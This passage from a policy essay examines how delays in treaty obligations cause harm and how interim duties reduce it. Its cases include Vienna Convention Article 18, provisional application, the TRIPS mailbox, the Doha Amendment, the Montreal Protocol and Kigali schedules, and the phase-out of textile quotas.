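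The fund could not have prevented the deaths, because it pays for recovery. It could have reduced the harm that follows a flood when a country cannot afford to rebuild, but the wait did less damage there than the fund's small size. The $20 million is less than half a per cent of Nepal's estimated recovery cost of $4.77 billion. Developing-country members of the board estimated economic damage from climate change at about $395 billion for 2025 alone, in a statement reported by Scoop's *Developing Countries Decry "Problematic" Loss And Damage Finance Gap*. If the fund had, in its first week, paid out every dollar pledged, it would have covered about 0.2 per cent of that. For a single district waiting for a $20 million project, however, the delay could matter a great deal.

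The board's reason for its July postponement was that the four projects that were ready, from Jamaica, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Haiti, would have used about 30 per cent of the original $250 million before anyone had assessed most of the others. Its lack of a procedure for emergencies is harder to defend. At COP31, an early draft asked the board to give priority to rapid payments and consider what events should trigger them. China wanted a deadline. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the European Union objected to singling out rapid payment, calling this micromanaging the board, and that the co-chairs removed the request. The adopted text only encourages the board to learn from its response to Nepal.

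### Ebola and the missing annex

In May 2026 the World Health Organization was responding to an Ebola outbreak while its member states again failed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on sharing pathogens, as Hindustan Times reported in *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. The missing annex is hard to blame for harm in the outbreak, because even if states had finished it that month, they would still have had to ratify the agreement. The agreement could have bound states by then only if they had finished the annex alongside the main text in May 2025 and collected the ratifications within about a year.

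If they had managed this, the country where the virus appeared would have known the terms on which it was sending samples and genetic data abroad. Laboratories and companies might have had to sign contracts setting out what they owed in return. The annex could have sped up work on tests and treatments if uncertainty about the terms was holding up samples, but it would have saved little time if laboratories already had what they needed.

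The benefits are also less certain than they appear, because the agreement's headline figure of 20 per cent of production applies only in a pandemic emergency, and an Ebola outbreak may never become one. Negotiators had not settled what companies should set aside in a public health emergency of international concern, which is a lower level of alarm. An annex also could not have allocated a vaccine that did not exist, or provided the nurses, isolation beds and contact tracing that an outbreak requires.

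Most of the exposure therefore lies in future outbreaks. If the annex slips from May 2026 to May 2027, the agreement will probably take effect about a year later. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is 2 per cent, the figure invented for the earlier bargaining example, that delay adds a 2 per cent chance that one arrives while states are still waiting.

### Firms that acted early

A firm that prepares on time can lose money if governments postpone the obligation. Suppose an owner borrows $10 million at 6 per cent to convert a plant before the solvent ban, and the clean process costs an extra $1 million a year to run. If the ban starts on time, competitors face similar costs and prices can rise to cover them. If it starts three years late, the owner pays $1.6 million a year in interest and extra running costs that competitors avoid, or $4.8 million in all.

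Shipowners can limit this risk by ordering ships that burn either conventional fuel or methanol. In October 2026, methanol cost about $26 more per gigajoule than fuel oil. At that gap, a ship that uses 400,000 gigajoules a year (about 10,000 tonnes of fuel oil) would save $10.3 million a year by burning oil until a carbon price makes methanol worthwhile. Its owner would then lose only the extra cost of the engine and tanks. But the ship would pollute as much as before, which leaves other people exposed. A company that built a plant to make the methanol has no such fallback unless it can find other customers.

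Postponement benefits other investors. Dnews, a Greek news site, describes the latest delay to the shipping framework as a reprieve for Greek shipowners. It reports that some owners with large investments in ships powered by liquefied natural gas have sided with the framework's opponents. These owners also invested early, expecting to use this fossil fuel during the transition, and the framework could make that choice expensive. Keeping a date therefore protects only the early investors who guessed the rule correctly. The losses a delay would cause them are a good reason not to move a date casually, but they don't justify keeping a rule that has turned out to be wrong.

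### When an immediate duty does harm

Applying a duty at once can hurt people who cannot yet meet it. Suppose discharges cause harm of 10 a year to people downstream. If the ban applied in the first year, it would cause harm of 16, because Belmar's plants would close and workers lose their jobs. As Belmar builds clean plants, the harm from having the ban in force falls by 3 each year until it reaches 1.

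Over six years, an immediate ban causes total harm of 51 and no ban causes 60. A ban that starts in the fourth year causes 42, with 30 from the discharges and 12 from the ban. A three-year wait therefore causes the least harm of the three, and only years of waiting beyond that count as exposure. However, this depends on Belmar building the clean plants. If it builds none, the harm from a ban stays at 16 a year, and the same reasoning would justify waiting indefinitely. The totals also don't show who bears the harm. People downstream bear the 30 from the discharges so that workers in Belmar can avoid a larger loss, and they may not have been asked.

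Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that many developing countries objected at COP31 to the harm done by trade measures such as the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. The mechanism places a charge on imports such as steel and cement, based on the carbon emitted in making them. A producer that cannot afford cleaner equipment may lose European customers as soon as the charge applies. The countries' objection does not establish how large the harm is, but it is a fair warning that a rule applied promptly can move costs onto poorer countries.

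Finance can also arrive too quickly to do much good. UNEP found that only 15 of 111 investments across 13 funds and facilities had a strong climate adaptation rationale, according to Down To Earth's *$305 billion needed, $28 billion delivered* (2026). Resilience was a secondary benefit in another 75, and 21 had no direct adaptation focus. Loans made up 55 per cent of adaptation finance in 2024, about half of them on commercial terms, so a rapid increase in lending could worsen debt in the countries it is meant to help. These are reasons to raise finance gradually and give more of it as grants, but not to hold it flat until 2035, which would leave recipients only one year to prepare for a threefold increase.

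The argument that a government needs time before it can meet an obligation is weakest when the government is rich and has promised money. Such a government already knows how to make payments, so it does not need until 2028 to prepare to pay a contribution it pledged in 2023.

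## Duties and measures that apply in the interim

Parties can limit the harm of a long wait by accepting smaller duties that apply at once. The law of treaties already imposes one such duty on every state that signs a treaty subject to ratification. Negotiators can add others, such as applying the treaty provisionally or freezing existing laws. They can also set up a political process to encourage early action, as governments did for climate policy in 2011.

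### The duty not to defeat a treaty

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state to refrain from acts that would "defeat the object and purpose" of a treaty that does not yet bind it. A state that has signed subject to ratification has this duty until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has consented to be bound has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Rydberg treats the rule as customary law, which also binds states that are not parties to the Vienna Convention.

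The convention does not define "defeat", but lawyers who worked on the rule gave examples. Hersch Lauterpacht imagined a state that promises to hand over territory and then, before ratifying, disposes of all the public property that should have passed with it. A Harvard research group in 1935 described a state that agrees not to fortify a place on its border and then fortifies it while ratification is pending. In both examples the state uses the wait to deprive the other side of what the treaty promised.

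Ordinary delay does not have that effect. Article 18 does not require a state to comply with a treaty early, so Belmar can discharge solvent at its usual rate in 2028, put off its ratification vote and build no clean plants. The ban will still work if Belmar joins later. Even a moderate rush of extra discharges would probably not defeat the treaty. The case against Belmar would be much stronger if it emptied its whole stock into the river and wiped out a fish species the treaty was meant to save.

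According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has found a breach of Article 18 itself. She suggests that the most relevant case is *Opel Austria*, in which an EU court in 1997 annulled an import duty on Austrian gearboxes. The EU had adopted the duty days before a free-trade agreement with Austria took effect. But the court relied on the EU's own principle that people may trust the law not to change unexpectedly, so the case is of little help in predicting how a dispute between two states would end.

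Article 18 also covers only part of many interim periods, because it stops applying to a state once the treaty is in force for that state. For Arvia, this happens in December 2029, three years before the solvent ban applies. From then on, Arvia must perform the treaty in good faith, which may include a similar duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. In a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the United States had such a duty under a treaty already in force between them. Arvia's neighbours could cite this judgment if Arvia multiplied its discharges in 2032.

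### How a signatory ends its duty

A signatory can end its duty under Article 18 without breaking any rule. In 2002 the United States wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court's statute and so had no legal obligations from its signature. Sudan sent a nearly identical note about the same treaty in 2008, and the United States did the same for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. A public statement may also be enough if it is formal and clear. At the conference that negotiated the Vienna Convention, the French delegation suggested that a state could show its intention not to join by defeating the treaty's purpose. Critics replied that this would make the rule pointless, since every breach would also end the duty.

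The American position on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is much less clear. After the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wrote about the government's intentions to several signatories, including China and Russia, but not to all of them or to the depositary. She promised that the United States would keep meeting its obligations as a signatory, and the country stayed in the treaty's preparatory commission. Rydberg doubts that the letters ended its duty as a signatory. The same doubt seems to apply to the first Trump administration's announcement that it would not seek ratification, because a government can decline to seek ratification without ruling it out for good.

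A nuclear test is probably the clearest way to defeat a test ban. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 but not its signature, so it presumably still has a signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty. States that have ratified could argue that, after thirty years, entry into force has been "unduly delayed" and the duty has lapsed. Under Article 18, that limit does not apply to states that have only signed. It would be strange if ratifying a treaty left a state freer than signing it, and one answer is that a state that has done both remains bound by its signature.

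### Provisional application

States that want more than this minimum can apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree in some other way. The *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, explains how this works. The guide is not binding, but most of it describes existing law.

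States can agree to provisional application in the treaty itself, in a separate treaty or through a decision of a conference or international organisation. A single state can also offer it in a declaration, but this works only if the other states accept it. Provisional application can start on signature, on a set date or when a state gives notice. From then on the provisions being applied are legally binding, and a state that breaks them is responsible under international law. The state cannot use its domestic law as an excuse unless the agreement on provisional application allows it.

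Provisional application normally ends when the treaty enters into force between the states concerned. A state can also end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, and there is no general notice period. This ease of exit is the main difference between provisional application and ratification. If Arvia and Belmar applied the solvent ban provisionally from 2028, Belmar could leave in 2029 by sending a letter, though it would still be responsible for any breach it had already committed.

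Negotiators can make it harder for a state to leave a treaty it applies provisionally. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, a signatory that ends provisional application must in most cases protect investments made during that period for another twenty years. Russia signed in 1994, never ratified, and ended provisional application in October 2009, so its duty to existing investors runs until October 2029. In 2014, arbitrators relied on the treaty when they awarded shareholders of the oil company Yukos about $50 billion, which is strong evidence that provisionally applied obligations are binding.

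Only about 3 per cent of the treaties registered with the UN since 1945 have been subject to provisional application, according to a study cited in a United Nations collection of state practice. Its use varies widely by region. Of 59 treaties concluded by the Economic Community of West African States between 1975 and 2010, 48 provided for it. The Organization of American States had registered no cases of provisional application in the twenty years before 2016. One reason may be that its treaties often need only two to six ratifications to enter into force, which shortens the wait.

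Whether states must opt in or opt out probably affects how many take part. A 1994 agreement revised the seabed-mining rules of the UN convention on the law of the sea. States that had supported its adoption in the General Assembly were to apply it provisionally from November 1994 unless they objected in writing. The UN registered 113 acts of provisional application of the agreement that year. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, states had to opt in, and could do so only for its two articles on arms exports. In *Second report on the provisional application of treaties*, Gómez-Robledo (2014) counted 18 states that had opted in about a year after the treaty opened for signature. Of these, 16 had already ratified it, so most needed little persuading. The treaties differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the default.

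Provisional application cannot help every treaty whose entry into force is delayed. A 2004 convention on ships' ballast water set compliance dates that began to pass before it had enough ratifications to enter into force. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) considered provisionally applying the convention's amendment procedure so that they could change the dates. The IMO's secretariat advised against this, because only parties can amend a treaty, and a treaty that is not in force has no parties. The amendments would also have taken about 24 months to enter into force, by which time the dates they were meant to change would have passed. The IMO's environment committee did not support the idea.

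### The GATT and Syria's chemical weapons

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was applied provisionally for longer than any other multilateral treaty. Governments negotiated it in 1947 alongside plans for an International Trade Organization. They did not want to delay the tariff cuts until the organisation existed, so they signed a separate protocol to apply the agreement provisionally from January 1948. The US Congress never approved the organisation, and the protocol remained the basis of world trade rules for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995.

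Starting the GATT early required a concession to governments, which had to apply many of its rules only as far as their existing legislation allowed. This exemption for older laws, known as grandfathering, let governments join without first asking their parliaments to change those laws. It was meant for a short wait but lasted for decades. Panels settling trade disputes limited the harm by applying the exemption only to laws that left the government no choice. In 1989, for example, a panel rejected Norway's use of it to defend limits on imported apples and pears.

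The GATT's history also raises the worry that provisional application removes the pressure to ratify. The International Organization for Migration told the UN that this often happens with its own agreements, because both sides come to rely on provisional application and make no further effort to bring the agreement into force. The effect is harder to establish for the GATT, because the planned trade organisation had serious opponents in Congress, who might have defeated it even if no provisional agreement had existed. In that case, governments might have had no general trade rules.

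Syria applied the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally for only a month. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. It deposited its accession on 14 September and declared that it would apply the convention provisionally until the convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October. On 27 September the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, relied on this declaration to adopt a binding plan for destroying the weapons. Gómez-Robledo credits that decision with making immediate implementation possible.

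Syria's declaration that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally had an unusual legal basis, because the convention has no clause on provisional application and its negotiators never discussed one. According to the International Law Commission, other states must expressly accept such a declaration, and silence is not enough. No party objected to Syria's declaration. The executive council's decision looks like acceptance, but only some of the parties sit on the council. Nobody had much reason to raise the issue while inspectors were preparing to leave for Damascus.

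Syria's declaration brought the duties forward by thirty days, which mattered because the weapons were in a war zone. Syria was also under other pressure to act. The UN Security Council adopted a binding resolution on the same day as the destruction plan, and the threat of air strikes remained. Even with the early start, Syria did not comply fully. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018.

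### Preparatory commissions

A treaty that relies on inspectors needs staff, equipment and procedures before it takes effect, so signatories often create a preparatory commission to provide them. The signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention set one up in January 1993, more than four years before the convention entered into force. Andrew Michie, a legal scholar whom Rydberg quotes, argues that by creating it the signatories implicitly agreed to apply parts of the convention provisionally, because the commission did work that the permanent organisation would otherwise have done.

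The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's commission has taken the most extensive interim measures, because the treaty's entry into force has been delayed for so long. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Of the stations, 170 record vibrations in the ground, 11 listen for sound in the oceans, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 collect radioactive particles. The commission already sends data from the working stations to member states. The stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

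Signatories could build and pay for stations before the treaty was in force because the host states had agreed to them. On-site inspection has to wait for entry into force because it may mean entering a country against its government's wishes. A preparatory commission can build confidence before entry into force and shorten the delay afterwards, but it cannot replace a duty that depends on compelling an unwilling state.

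### A standstill and a mailbox

A standstill is a duty not to make matters worse during the interim period. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) combined a standstill with a long deferral. It entered into force in January 1995, but developing countries had until 2000 to apply most of it. Those that did not yet grant patents on certain kinds of product, such as medicines, had until 2005 to do so. Article 65.5 barred countries using these periods from changing their laws or practice in ways that made them less consistent with the agreement.

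This standstill applied to rules rather than to what people did under them. A similar clause in the Solvent Convention would stop Belmar from relaxing its discharge limits in 2030, but its plants could still discharge more if the existing limits allowed it. Such a clause would not have prevented the rush to fish around the Phoenix Islands either, because boats could fish more there without any change in the law. A cap on fishing days at the level before the announcement would have been a better safeguard.

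A breach of Article 65.5 can also be hard to prove. The complaining country has to show what the old law was, how it changed and that the change made the law less consistent with the agreement. The United States accused Indonesia of a breach in a dispute over trademarks and a "national car" programme, but a WTO panel rejected the claim in 1998.

TRIPS dealt with a different problem, that inventions could lose their eligibility for patents during the wait, by requiring a "mailbox" for applications. An invention has to be new to qualify for a patent. If a company published a new drug in 1996 but could not apply for a patent in India until 2005, the drug would no longer be new and could never be patented there. Under Article 70.8, a country without patents on medicines and farm chemicals had to start accepting applications for them in January 1995. It did not have to examine the applications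 until its transition period ended, but it then had to judge them as if it were still the filing date.

If a company applied in March 1996 and India granted the patent in March 2006, the company would have ten years of protection left, because patents last twenty years from filing. Other manufacturers could sell cheap copies until 2005, which was the purpose of the deferral. A mailbox application did not guarantee a patent. In 2006, India's patent office rejected an application that Novartis had filed in 1998 for a form of the cancer drug Glivec.

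India was slow to give the mailbox a legal basis. Its president issued a temporary ordinance at the end of 1994, but it lapsed in March 1995, and parliament did not pass a law to replace it. The government told the patent offices to keep accepting applications anyway. The United States complained to the WTO that this was not enough because India's patent law still required officials to reject applications for medicines. India replied that each country could choose its own method.

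In December 1997 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that India could choose how to receive mailbox applications, but held that its method needed a sound legal basis. A competitor might have persuaded an Indian court that the government's instructions were contrary to the patent law, and the applicants would then have lost their filing dates. TRIPS also required exclusive marketing rights, for up to five years, for some products whose patent applications were waiting in the mailbox. India argued that it needed no system for granting these rights until a company asked for them, but the Appellate Body found that it should already have had one. India changed its law in 1999 and backdated the change to January 1995.

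The mailbox duty was easier to enforce than Article 18 because it set a specific task and a starting date, and the WTO already had a tribunal to hear complaints. The duty also protected inventors who were waiting for the new rule, without cancelling the deferral. When India began granting these patents in 2005, it also protected companies that had relied on the old rule. Those that had invested heavily in making the drugs could continue if they paid a reasonable royalty.

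### The Durban Platform

Climate negotiators used political means to try to secure action during a long wait. In Durban in 2011 they agreed to negotiate by 2015 a new agreement that would take effect from 2020. Small island states and others feared that little would happen in the meantime, so the negotiating group, known as the Durban Platform, also had to find ways to cut emissions further before 2020. This task was called workstream 2. Workstream 1, the negotiation of the new agreement, led to the Paris Agreement.

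Workstream 2 mainly produced expert meetings on ways of cutting emissions, such as renewable energy, and summaries of those meetings for ministers. Its last major result was part of the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement in December 2015. The UNFCCC's *Draft decision on workstream 2 of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (2015) shows where the talks stood two months earlier, and Bose's *COP21 decision on enhanced action prior to 2020* reports what the parties adopted.

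| Subject | Draft, October 2015 | Decision, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratifying the Doha Amendment, which set emission limits for 2013–2020 | Invites countries to ratify | Urges them to ratify, with no deadline |
| Finance before 2020 | Recognises that more is needed | Strongly urges rich countries to increase it, with a roadmap to $100 billion a year by 2020 |
| Dialogue on carrying out earlier promises | One in 2017, not yet agreed | One in 2016 |
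| Expert meetings on cutting emissions | Continue to 2020, with a review in 2018 | Continue to 2020, with a review in 2017 |
| Expert meetings on adaptation | Undecided | Begin in 2016 |

The language became somewhat firmer and some dates moved forward, but nothing in the right-hand column obliges a country to emit less before 2020. The Like-Minded Developing Countries had wanted a stronger process. One option in a draft of 9 December was a yearly assessment, until 2020, of whether countries were keeping their earlier promises and whether finance was adequate, along with the development of measures to close the gaps. Developed countries opposed it, and the parties settled for the single dialogue. Bose attributes the opposition to an unwillingness to cut emissions further. He was writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, but the drafts he quotes show that the proposal was scaled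 back.

In December 2019 the parties held a review of action before 2020. *Developing countries call for measures to address pre-2020 gaps*, by Teh for Third World Network, reports that South Africa said countries had never raised the pledges they made at earlier summits, and that India said no developed country had strengthened its target under the Doha Amendment. India, China and South Africa wanted a two-year programme to close the remaining gaps after 2020. Saint Lucia's minister, speaking of the Caribbean countries' position, wanted to concentrate on future action instead of backward-looking programmes. By 2019 a programme could not have changed much before 2020, but it could have made governments account for what they had not done.

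Finance also fell short of the $100 billion goal for 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, later calculated that developed countries had provided and mobilised $83.3 billion that year. The Paris decision had extended the goal to 2025, which continued the funding but reduced the consequences of missing the 2020 date.

This record cannot show how much workstream 2 changed. Countries may have copied policies they heard about at the expert meetings, and nobody can measure what they would have done otherwise. But the workstream was meant to raise ambition before 2020. It gave governments places to discuss further cuts but no new reason to make them, and it achieved little by the test its own parties applied in 2019, which was whether countries had strengthened their pledges.

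### The Doha Amendment

The Kyoto Protocol's first limits on developed countries' emissions ended in 2012. That December, its parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which set new limits for 1 January 2013 to 31 December 2020. The amendment could enter into force only ninety days after 144 countries, three quarters of the protocol's parties, had accepted it. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

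The negotiators had expected a gap and allowed countries to apply the amendment provisionally if they notified the depositary. Countries that did not apply it provisionally were to carry out their commitments from January 2013 "in a manner consistent with their national legislation or domestic processes", according to the climate secretariat's account in the United Nations collection. This worked well enough where such legislation existed, as in the European Union, which had put a 20 per cent cut by 2020 into law in 2009. But for almost eight years, a government with weaker laws could fall short of its commitments without breaching the amendment.

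The failure to bring the amendment into force was probably not the main cause of the gap in emission cuts, although China said it was at the 2019 review, when 134 countries had ratified. India told the same meeting that the amendment's targets averaged 18 per cent, while scientists had called for cuts of 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. Even if every country had ratified in 2013 and met its target exactly, the cuts would have been 7 to 22 percentage points too small. Several large emitters, including the United States and Japan, also had no target for the period.

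The activist Nathan Thanki contrasted the Doha Amendment's slow progress with the Paris Agreement, which entered into force within a year. Some of the difference came from their thresholds for entry into force. The Paris Agreement needed 55 parties responsible for 55 per cent of emissions, so a few large emitters could bring it close to entry into force. The Doha Amendment needed 144 acceptances, and most of them had to come from countries that had no target under it. Those governments had little reason to hurry, even though they had little to lose by accepting it.

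The amendment still had some legal effect when it entered into force on the last day of the eight-year period. Each target limited a country's total emissions over those eight years, so reviewers could check compliance only after the period ended, and a country over its limit could still buy emission allowances from others. The amendment made the final accounts binding, but it came too late to influence which power stations countries had built or how much coal they had burned.

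## Schedules, reviews and defaults that bring the later obligation into effect

The Doha Amendment became binding on the day its limits expired. Other treaties have brought deferred duties into effect on time, usually by splitting a large duty into dated steps and making those dates easier to meet than to abandon. The Montreal Protocol has done this the longest.

### The Montreal Protocol's moving dates

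In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their production and consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer. Developed countries had to freeze both at 1986 levels in 1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels in 1993 and 50% in 1998. The parties replaced this schedule twice within five years of the agreement.

| Schedule for the main CFCs | Cut of at least half | Complete phase-out |
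|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Mid-1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1994 (by three quarters) | 1996 |
| Developing countries | 2005 | 2010 |

A developed country that used 100 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could have used 935 tonnes between 1994 and 2009 under the 1987 schedule, but only 50 tonnes under the Copenhagen schedule, apart from small exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

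The parties could move quickly because the protocol lets them make "adjustments" to the controls on substances it already lists. If they can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after the depositary announces it, without ratification, and a party that objects to the new date can avoid it only by leaving the protocol.

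Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both procedures at their second meeting, in London, and their fourth, in Copenhagen, according to the UN handbook on the protocol.

The adjustment procedure does not favour stricter controls over weaker ones, so it cannot explain why the parties tightened theirs. Part of the reason was new scientific evidence. The protocol requires expert panels to report at least every four years, and by 1990 it was clear that ozone loss was worse than governments had assumed. Chemical companies had also developed substitutes, and those that had invested in them stood to gain from an earlier ban. The procedure let governments respond to these developments within months, whereas ratification could have taken years.

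### Ten years' grace and a fund

Developing countries could delay each step by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person. This condition capped their use during the wait, because a country that exceeded the limit could lose the delay.

The ten years ran from the dates agreed in London. When the Copenhagen meeting brought the developed countries' phase-out forward to 1996, the developing countries' date stayed at 2010, so the gap grew to fourteen years. Factories in developed countries could also keep making some CFCs for developing ones. The London text, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, let producers exceed their limit by up to ten per cent of their 1986 output for this purpose. The different dates also created a black market, as smugglers carried cheap CFCs into countries that had already banned them.

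At the London meeting, the parties created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries pay for new equipment. It covers "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of complying. If a refrigerator factory in Belmar would have spent $1 million on a new production line anyway, and a CFC-free line costs $1.4 million, the fund pays the $400,000 difference. Developed countries contribute according to the UN budget scale, whereas contributions to the loss and damage fund are voluntary.

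The protocol also links developing countries' obligations to the promised finance. A developing country that has taken every practicable step can notify the other parties that it cannot comply because the finance is inadequate. The parties must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. This gives donors who want the schedule kept a reason to provide the finance.

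Most developed countries met the 1996 date, but Russia and several of its neighbours did not, and Russia kept producing CFCs until 2000. Developing countries had almost entirely stopped by 2010. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. Because governments had been reporting almost no production, scientists discovered the violation only by measuring the atmosphere.

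### The Kigali timetable

HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Because the protocol did not list HFCs, the parties could not control them by adjustment and spent seven years negotiating an amendment, which they adopted in Kigali in 2016. By mid-2026, 173 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a draft briefing still open for comment.

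The amendment sets a different timetable for each group of countries, as UNEP's *Annex F* summarises.

| | Developed countries | Developing countries, Group 1 | Developing countries, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: average HFC use in | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Added share of the HCFC baseline | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2019 | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
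| Later cuts | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 |
| Last cut | 85% in 2036 | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states, where some of the alternatives work less well in the heat. Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian countries follow the developed countries' schedule, but with a more generous baseline and smaller first cuts of 5 per cent in 2020 and 35 per cent in 2025.

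The second row of the table makes the early limits looser than they look. HCFCs are an older family of refrigerants that many countries were still replacing with HFCs, so the negotiators left room for HFC use to grow. Suppose a Group 1 country used 100 units of HFCs a year in 2020–2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 60. Its baseline under the Kigali Amendment is 100 plus 65 per cent of 60, or 139. The freeze lets it use 39 per cent more than it did in 2020–2022, and the 2029 cut still allows 125. The limit falls below its earlier use only in 2035, when it drops to 97.

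UNEP reports that all but one of the developed countries had met their first two targets and that almost all of Group 1 had met the freeze. The developed countries' result is better evidence that the amendment works, because a country is unlikely to cut by 40 per cent without trying.

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries they peaked in 2022, before any of those countries' limits applied, which UNEP calls a significant achievement. But 2022 was also the last year that counted towards Group 1's baseline, so the fall could reflect baseline inflation as well as early switching, and total figures can't be used to tell the two apart. Group 2's baseline years end in December 2026, and a similar drop in its figures for 2027 would make baseline inflation a more likely explanation.

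A country cannot gain time by ratifying late. According to *Looking back on 2025*, a review by the International Institute of Refrigeration, six countries that joined in 2025, including Azerbaijan and Nepal, have a freeze date of 2024. States that do not join will face a ban on trading HFCs with parties from 2033. The Multilateral Fund has also approved $171.8 million for the first stage of 91 countries' plans, an average of about $1.9 million each. Part of this money pays for training technicians and customs officers.

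The weakest part of the timetable is the end of Group 2's schedule. Through 2046 these countries have to cut HFC use by only 30 per cent from their baseline, but on 1 January 2047 they must cut a further 55 percentage points. The parties can still bring that cut forward by adjustment, because HFCs are now on the list. An earlier trade agreement left a similar share of its obligations to the last day and had no such procedure.

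### Textiles and the last 49 per cent

For decades, rich countries used quotas to limit imports of textiles and clothing from poorer ones. The WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* gave the importing countries ten years from January 1995 to bring these products under normal trade rules, which do not allow such quotas.

| Date | Share of 1990 import volume to integrate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
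| 1 January 1995 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 January 1998 | 17% | 33% |
| 1 January 2002 | 18% | 51% |
| 1 January 2005 | The remaining 49% | 100% |

The percentages covered every product in the agreement's annex, including many that had never been under a quota, so the almost even steps before the last don't measure how quickly quotas were removed. Importing countries chose which products to integrate at each step. The agreement required them to include something from each of four groups (yarns, fabrics, made-up articles and clothing) but set no minimum for any group.

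Suppose a country imported 100 units in 1990, 50 of them under quota. It had to integrate 51 units by 2002, so it could choose the 50 unrestricted units and one restricted unit, meet every deadline, and leave 98 per cent of its quotas untouched until 2005. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported that about half of European and American imports were restricted, as in this example, and that importers left about 80 per cent of their restricted goods to the final phase. They did somewhat more than the minimum, but exporters still had to wait ten years for most of what the agreement had promised them.

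The agreement also required importers to raise the yearly growth rate of each remaining quota by 16 per cent in 1995, by a further 25 per cent in 1998 and by another 27 per cent in 2002. A quota of 100 that had been growing by 6 per cent a year would reach 234 by the end of 2004, compared with 179 at the old rate. One that had been growing by 1 per cent a year would reach only 116, compared with 110. Because the increases were proportional to the old rates, they gave the least help to exporters whose quotas had barely been growing.

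If the steps had counted only restricted goods, the country in the example would have had to free at least 25.5 of its 50 restricted units by 2002 instead of one. The Kigali Amendment, in the text published by the UK government (2024), uses a better unit. It measures HFCs in carbon dioxide equivalents, so a country gets the most credit for cutting the gases that warm the climate most. The country can still choose which gas to cut first, but giving up something harmless would not count towards its target.

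Importing countries did keep to the final date. In 2004 textile manufacturers in several countries campaigned to extend the quotas to the end of 2007. But the agreement was due to terminate on the first day of its 121st month, and its terms ruled out an extension. Governments that wanted to keep their quotas would have needed the exporting countries to agree to a new deal. The quotas ended on 1 January 2005.

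Chinese clothing exports to Europe and the United States then rose so sharply that both restored limits. The European Union agreed with China in June 2005 to restrict ten kinds of product until the end of 2007. Retailers had already ordered far more than this allowed, and tens of millions of garments piled up in European ports until the two sides compromised that September. The United States made a similar agreement for 2006 to 2008. Both agreements relied on a special safeguard that China had accepted when it joined the WTO, so Europe and the United States could not limit other exporters in the same way.

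A more even schedule would probably have softened the shock, though China's entry into the WTO in 2001 would have disrupted the market anyway. Naumann (2005), in *Textiles and Clothing*, expected large shifts in trade and production, and smaller exporters feared losing orders that the quotas had in effect reserved for them. The long wait was meant to give everyone time to adjust, but importers that kept their quotas until the last day also shielded their own factories from the competition that would have made them adjust.

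### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Unlike the textiles agreement, which needed no further decision in 2005, treaties that regulate technology need new decisions, and the technology can become obsolete before every state ratifies them. Governments adopted several sets of amendments to a 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none entered into force, because two thirds of the parties had to accept each one and too few acted. The convention that replaced it in 1974 introduced tacit acceptance, which treats a state that does not object to an amendment as having accepted it.

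The shipping treaty MARPOL uses the same method for amendments to its annexes. A two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting adopts an amendment and sets an acceptance date at least ten months later. The parties are treated as having accepted the amendment on that date unless a third of them, or parties with half the world's merchant tonnage, have objected. It enters into force six months after that date, so the minimum for the Net-Zero Framework is sixteen months from adoption.

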